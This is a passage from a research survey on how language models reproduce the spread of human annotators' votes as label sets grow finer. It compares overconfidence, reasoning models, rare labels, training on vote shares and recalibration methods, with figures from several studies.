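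Agreement between models and people can also vary greatly when the number of labels stays the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* used two-label tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Three doctoral students, who were also the paper's authors, labelled all the texts, as did 13 language models. Except for one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. On tasks where the students agreed less, the models agreed with them less too. Any change that makes a task more ambiguous can therefore lower both the model's score and the human baseline, even if the labels are no finer.

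In the same study, the result depends on which people serve as the human baseline. The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students substantially less than the models did. The models would therefore seem better than people if the crowd workers were the baseline, but about equal to people if the students were.

Models sometimes fall far behind people on fine labels. *ATBench* (2026) tests whether models can diagnose why an AI agent behaved unsafely, using detailed categories for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. Three computer science students labelled 50 cases, and on both risk and harm they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on average. The type of failure was more ambiguous, which explains part of the models' difficulty, but the best model still scored far below the students, getting only 16.5% of those labels right. The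 benchmark accepts one answer per case, so it doesn't measure how well models predict disagreement.

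## What do models get wrong when there are many labels, and what helps?

When each item has only a few votes, even a perfect model's score can fall as labels become finer. Real models also make several kinds of mistake that lower scores more when labels are finer. They tend to put nearly all their probability on one label. They also confuse labels that people use context to tell apart, and they give rare labels too little probability. Training on annotators' votes has brought the largest improvements. Adjusting a trained model's probabilities helped almost as much with a few labels, but much less in a test with 28.

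### Too much probability on one label

Suppose four of ten annotators choose astronomy, four choose physics and two choose painting. A model that gives astronomy 100% scores 0.80 on the main classes, because eight of the ten votes went to science. It scores only 0.40 on the divisions. The model is equally overconfident in both cases, but it misses more of the disagreement on the divisions because they separate astronomy from physics.

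*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) measured this overconfidence in tasks where one text can have several labels. The researchers prompted Llama 3 models from 2024 with ten labelled examples and a new text, and the models wrote out the new text's labels one after another. Each time a model was about to write a label, the researchers read off the probability of every label, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, and recorded the two highest.

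One test used tweets with 11 possible emotions, and 86% of the tweets had at least two. The smaller model, before any chat training, typically assigned about 40% of the probability to its top emotion, while the larger chat model assigned close to 100%.

A probability near 100% doesn't prove that the model has ruled out the other emotions, because it may only reflect which one to write first. If so, the second most probable emotion should usually come next. But when the models wrote a second emotion, it was this runner-up only 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. If the runner-up didn't come next, it usually never appeared. Qwen 2.5 models, also from 2024, behaved the same way. The probabilities at any one step are therefore a poor guide to the full set of labels the model will give, and a poor substitute for annotators' vote shares.

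Ma and colleagues gave each label the highest probability that it reached at any step. For the larger chat model, this slightly reduced the summed difference from the human shares, from 1.31 to 1.27 on seven groups of emotions and from 1.07 to 0.92 on six moral themes. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, came much closer to the human shares after training on human labels, with differences of 0.63 and 0.43. Each label has its own yes-or-no share in these tasks, so the sums don't convert into distributional similarity.

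*Koa-decision* (2026) represents each label by a single token, so the model produces a probability for every label in one step instead of writing labels in sequence. It also trains the model to divide its probability among all the labels that apply. This training is essential, because Ma and colleagues found that the probabilities were already too concentrated at the first step. To reproduce disagreement, the training targets would also have to be the share of annotators who chose each label, not just a list of the labels that apply.

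Overconfidence lowers a model's score more when there are many labels, but long label lists don't cause it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the advice of 25 language models with people's preferences in short scenarios, and measured how often each group favoured one type of response. Where people were divided, all 25 models were much more one-sided than the people. For most models, the gap shrank as people agreed more.

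Asking models for the probability of each label recovers some of the missing spread. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested this with three recent models on 3,575 news sentences, each labelled by five annotators as factual, opinion or a mixture. For Claude Sonnet 5, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' votes fell from 0.259 with the top label alone to 0.130 with the full probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-32B improved by similar amounts.

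The improvement was smaller on hate speech, where GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence fell from 0.293 to 0.268. Among the news sentences that a model called mixed, those it gave a higher probability of being mixed didn't get clearly more human votes for that label. Both tasks had only a few labels, so they don't show how well these 2026 models would divide their probability among dozens.

### Reasoning models on divided items

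Many recent models write long reasoning before they answer. Developers train them on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, which may prepare them poorly for questions on which people disagree. Ni and colleagues tested this on five sets of yes-or-no questions about hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. They compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models from early 2025 with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model wrote an estimate of the percentage of annotators who would answer yes.

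For each dataset, Ni and colleagues picked 200 items where the minority had between a third and half of the votes. The reasoning models came closer to the human distribution in only 18% of 50 comparisons on these items. The models came closer in 62% of comparisons on 1,000 randomly drawn items per dataset, where people agreed more often.

The size of the disadvantage depends on the prompt. The table gives the average distributional similarity on the divided items, calculated from the distances Ni and colleagues report.

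| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Chat model, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Reasoning model | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better on average than chat models that answered immediately, but worse than chat models that reasoned briefly. Reasoning itself is therefore not the problem. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer made little difference.

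All six averages are also lower than the score of a predictor that always answers 50%. The share of "yes" votes on every divided item lies between one third and two thirds, so this predictor would be off by at most 17 points and score at least 0.83. These items show whether a model spreads its probability widely enough, but not whether it can tell which items divide people.

Ni and colleagues read 40 pairs of answers to find out why the models differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's text was mostly about the written guidelines and was based on the assumption that all annotators would apply them the same way. The chat model's text discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on checkable answers encourages a search for one right answer, though a written explanation may not show what produced the percentage the model gave.

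Larger models don't reliably help either. They predicted the majority label better in 87% of 30 settings, but matched the label distribution better on items that divided annotators in only 57%. Every question had two labels, so the study can't show whether reasoning models' disadvantage grows as labels become finer.

### Emotions without obvious words

Spreading probability more widely helps only if it goes to the right labels. A study by Inoshita and colleagues, published in April 2026, shows how often it goes to the wrong ones when there are 28 emotions. They had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, ten times at each of four temperature settings. For each comment, they used the counts of each model's answers as its distribution.

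The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four prompted models, compared with 0.30 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same collection. Entropy correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24 for the prompted models and 0.47 for RoBERTa.

Overconfidence explains only part of this gap. Raising the temperature from its lowest to its highest setting cut GPT-5.4-mini's divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from 0.547 to 0.454. The prompted models also did badly on comments where all annotators chose the same emotion, with divergences between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa.

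To explain why the models did better on emotions such as gratitude and love, Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion by how openly people express it. Half of the score came from the similarity in meaning between the emotion's name and the comments given that label, and half from how many of those comments contained a word that a standard dictionary links to the emotion. For each emotion, they also measured the correlation across comments between the share of people who chose it and the share of the model's answers that named it. This correlation averaged 0.47 for the five most openly expressed emotions, which included love and sadness, and 0.19 for the five least openly expressed, which included relief and disapproval.

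Across all 28 labels, the score for open expression correlated at 0.51 with how well the models tracked people's choices. The dictionary half of the score did not reliably predict this by itself. The results therefore suggest that models track people's choices better when a label's name closely fits the text, but they don't show that models simply detect emotional words.

Three of the models overused "disapproval" by 16 to 27 percentage points and "annoyance" by about 10, and they underused "neutral" by 12 to 14. Merging the emotions into positive, negative and neutral would hide confusions between two negative emotions, but not errors where a negative emotion replaced "neutral".

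RoBERTa's advantage may come partly from having been trained on some of the sampled comments, since the sample came from the same collection as its training data. It had also learned the annotators' conventions, such as choosing "neutral" when in doubt, which a prompted model could not reliably follow unless its instructions spelled them out.

The divergences also contain an unknown amount of sampling noise, because each comment had only three to five annotators. Suppose a large group would divide equally among four emotions. A model that predicted those shares exactly would still have an average divergence of 0.27 when scored against three votes, close to RoBERTa's overall score. A perfect model's divergence on the whole dataset would depend on how divided a large group would be over each comment, so we can't tell how much of RoBERTa's remaining 0.30 is error.

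### Rare labels

A finer label set divides the same training data among more labels, and some get very few examples. In the sample of 2,000 Reddit comments, "neutral" applied to 451 and "grief" to 23. A model trained on few examples of a label has little chance to learn what it means, and even less to learn when a minority of people would choose it.

Some training methods also reward a model for leaving out rare labels. Costa and Kosseim trained their discourse models to reduce the average absolute error in each label's share, so the best prediction for a label is its median share of the votes, as in the earlier psychology example. With ten annotators, that median is zero for every label with a true share below about 7%, and a fine label set has many such labels. Cross-entropy training doesn't reward leaving them out, but the cross-entropy version of Costa and Kosseim's earlier model still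 matched annotators less well at every level.

Instructions can push models away from rare labels too. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali comments from social media. They told the models, when unsure, to choose "other" as the topic, "neutral" as the sentiment, and "no" for both hate speech and sarcasm. The models marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference set checked against human judgement. They missed 79% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones.

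The models' kappa for sarcasm was about 0. Raw agreement would have hidden the problem, because most of their answers were the fallback labels.

Requiring the label "other" when a model is uncertain could do more damage with finer labels. A model might be confident that a sentence is about science but uncertain whether it is about astronomy or physics. If it then has to answer "other", the answer loses the correct main class, science. Letting annotators repeat the main class, as Barrett and colleagues did, avoids this.

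### Training on votes and passing down coarse predictions

Training on annotators' votes can correct several of these faults, because the model learns what the labels mean, how often people use them and how widely the votes spread. In Ni and colleagues' study, the small model DeBERTa averaged a similarity of 0.82 on the randomly drawn items after training on vote shares. The much larger prompted models averaged between 0.75 and 0.77 without examples. The best prompted models did better than DeBERTa only on the data on chatbot answers.

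Trained models' lead seems to grow as labels become finer. In their 2025 study of DiscoGeM 2.0, Costa and Kosseim compared two versions of RoBERTa with GPT-4o from 2024 and Llama-4-Maverick from 2025. They gave the two large models examples and the list of connecting words that annotators had used. The table shows Jensen-Shannon distances for the English passages, and lower distances are better.

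| | 4 labels | 17 labels | Finest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, coarse predictions passed down | 0.327 | 0.478 | 0.541 |
| RoBERTa, separate outputs | 0.329 | 0.498 | 0.569 |
| GPT-4o | 0.373 | 0.559 | 0.657 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.423 | 0.641 | 0.711 |

With 4 labels, GPT-4o's distance was 0.046 larger than that of the better RoBERTa version, and with the finest labels it was 0.116 larger. Part of this gap may come from conventions that only a trained model had enough examples to learn. For instance, annotators may prefer one connecting word over another that fits equally well. Newer language models might narrow the gap.

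The first two rows isolate the effect of using the hierarchy. Both versions represent a passage as a list of numbers and predict labels at three levels. The version with separate outputs predicts each level from that list alone. In the other version, a small network converts the four coarse probabilities into a list of the same length, and the model mixes the two lists. It predicts the 17 middle labels from this mixture, then includes those predictions in the mixture it uses for the finest labels. It learns during training how much weight to give each part.

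Passing predictions from coarser to finer levels reduced the distance by 0.028 for the finest labels and 0.020 for the middle ones. The difference of 0.002 at the coarsest level is smaller than the variation between training runs. Improvement was unlikely there because the coarse output receives nothing from the other levels. The original DiscoGeM collection showed the same pattern, with the largest reduction for the finest labels. Passing predictions down offsets only a small part of the increase in distance from the coarsest level to the finest.

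Dividing the training data further to learn a profile of each annotator is riskier. Yung and colleagues' profile model had the best similarity score with 5 labels, but its score fell to 0.41 with 17.

Researchers can also train large language models on vote shares. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) does this for models that rate the quality of other models' answers. It trains them to reduce the KL divergence between their predicted distribution and the distribution of human ratings. It also alters the human distributions slightly during training so the models don't rely too heavily on the exact split among a few votes.

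### Adjusting a finished model

Recalibration takes less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and only transforms its probabilities. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared recalibration with other remedies on 14 sets of human judgements, most of them on short rating scales. The figures below are average Jensen-Shannon distances for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. They use natural logarithms, so the maximum possible distance is 0.83.

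| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Correction inside the model | 0.352 |
| Training on the distribution of ratings | 0.338 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without changing the order of its probabilities, while Dirichlet calibration can also move probability from one label to another. Comparing their results helps show whether a model was overconfident or favoured the wrong labels. On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling cut the distance from 0.371 to 0.220 and Dirichlet calibration cut it only slightly further, to 0.214, so most of the correctable error was overconfidence. For ratings of whether a summary was consistent with its source, temperature scaling cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.622 and Dirichlet calibration cut it to 0.209, so the model's main error was favouring the wrong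 points on the scale.

Lyu and colleagues also tested NAPHA, a recalibration method for language models used as judges, which Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues published in September 2026. NAPHA reached 0.449, and a variant that uses log-probabilities reached 0.396, so the older Dirichlet method did better in this comparison.

Lyu and colleagues' own method makes the correction inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and this method adds a small learned adjustment, which varies by item, to the numbers at one layer. It trains about 115,000 values, compared with 10.1 million for their version of training on the distribution of ratings.

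When the researchers calculated the adjustment from each test item's own human ratings, the distance fell to 0.179. The later layers can therefore produce distributions close to the human ones, but predicting which adjustment a new item needs is harder. Some of that 0.179 reflects chance variation in the votes, which no method could predict from the item alone.

Recalibration helped less with the 28 emotions in Inoshita and colleagues' study. They tried three methods, fitting each on four fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest. The table shows average Jensen-Shannon divergences.

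| Model | Unchanged | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Bias correction subtracts the average amount by which a model overuses each emotion. Isotonic regression learns a curve for each emotion that never slopes downwards and converts the model's share into the expected human share. It cut the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but raised it by 4% for Qwen3-8B, which had less bias to correct. Even for those three models, more than a third of the comments showed no improvement. No recalibrated model came near RoBERTa's 0.30.

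Temperature scaling helped little, partly because the researchers estimated the probabilities from a model's 40 answers. If an emotion never appears in those answers, its probability is 0 and stays 0 at any temperature. Isotonic regression can raise that 0, but it can't fix a model that gives an emotion more probability on the comments where fewer people see it. It also has to fit its curve for grief to fewer than 20 comments.

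These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the number of labels may not be the only reason for the weaker result. Scoring the same predictions at two levels of detail would test this directly, but neither study did so. Flexible recalibration still needs more data as the number of labels grows. Dirichlet calibration learns a weight for every pair of labels plus one value per label, which is 30 values for 5 labels and 10,100 for 100.

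### Examples in the prompt and groups of models

Adding examples to the prompt requires no training, but the effect is unpredictable. Ni and colleagues used five examples: two where people agreed on yes, two where they agreed on no, and one where they disagreed. On the randomly drawn items, the examples brought the model's stated distribution closer to the human one in 80% of comparisons for hate speech, but in none for chatbot answers.

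Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B (2024), on hate speech, offensive language and abuse tasks with two labels each. They chose prompt examples that resembled the new text, had divided annotators, or both. The choice of examples made a noticeable difference, but their order made little. Prompts with examples often failed to bring out the full range of human judgements. Asking a model to consider several perspectives, without any examples, was more promising.

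Examples may mostly teach a model what an answer should look like. Ma and colleagues found that the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of examples with several labels. A researcher could use this to make a model's answers more varied, but the extra labels might not appear on the texts people disagree about. Fine label sets are also hard to cover, since five examples can't illustrate each of 28 emotions even once.

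Combining several models also spreads the probability more widely. This works best if the models disagree about the same items as people do, as they did in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. In that study, each model's agreement with one of three human coders dropped sharply on texts where the other two coders had disagreed.

In the German parliamentary debates, combining three models helped more with ten labels than with four, although averaging alone can produce some of that gain. Combining models helps less when they make the same errors. On ChaosNLI, 32 combined models were worth only two to four human votes.
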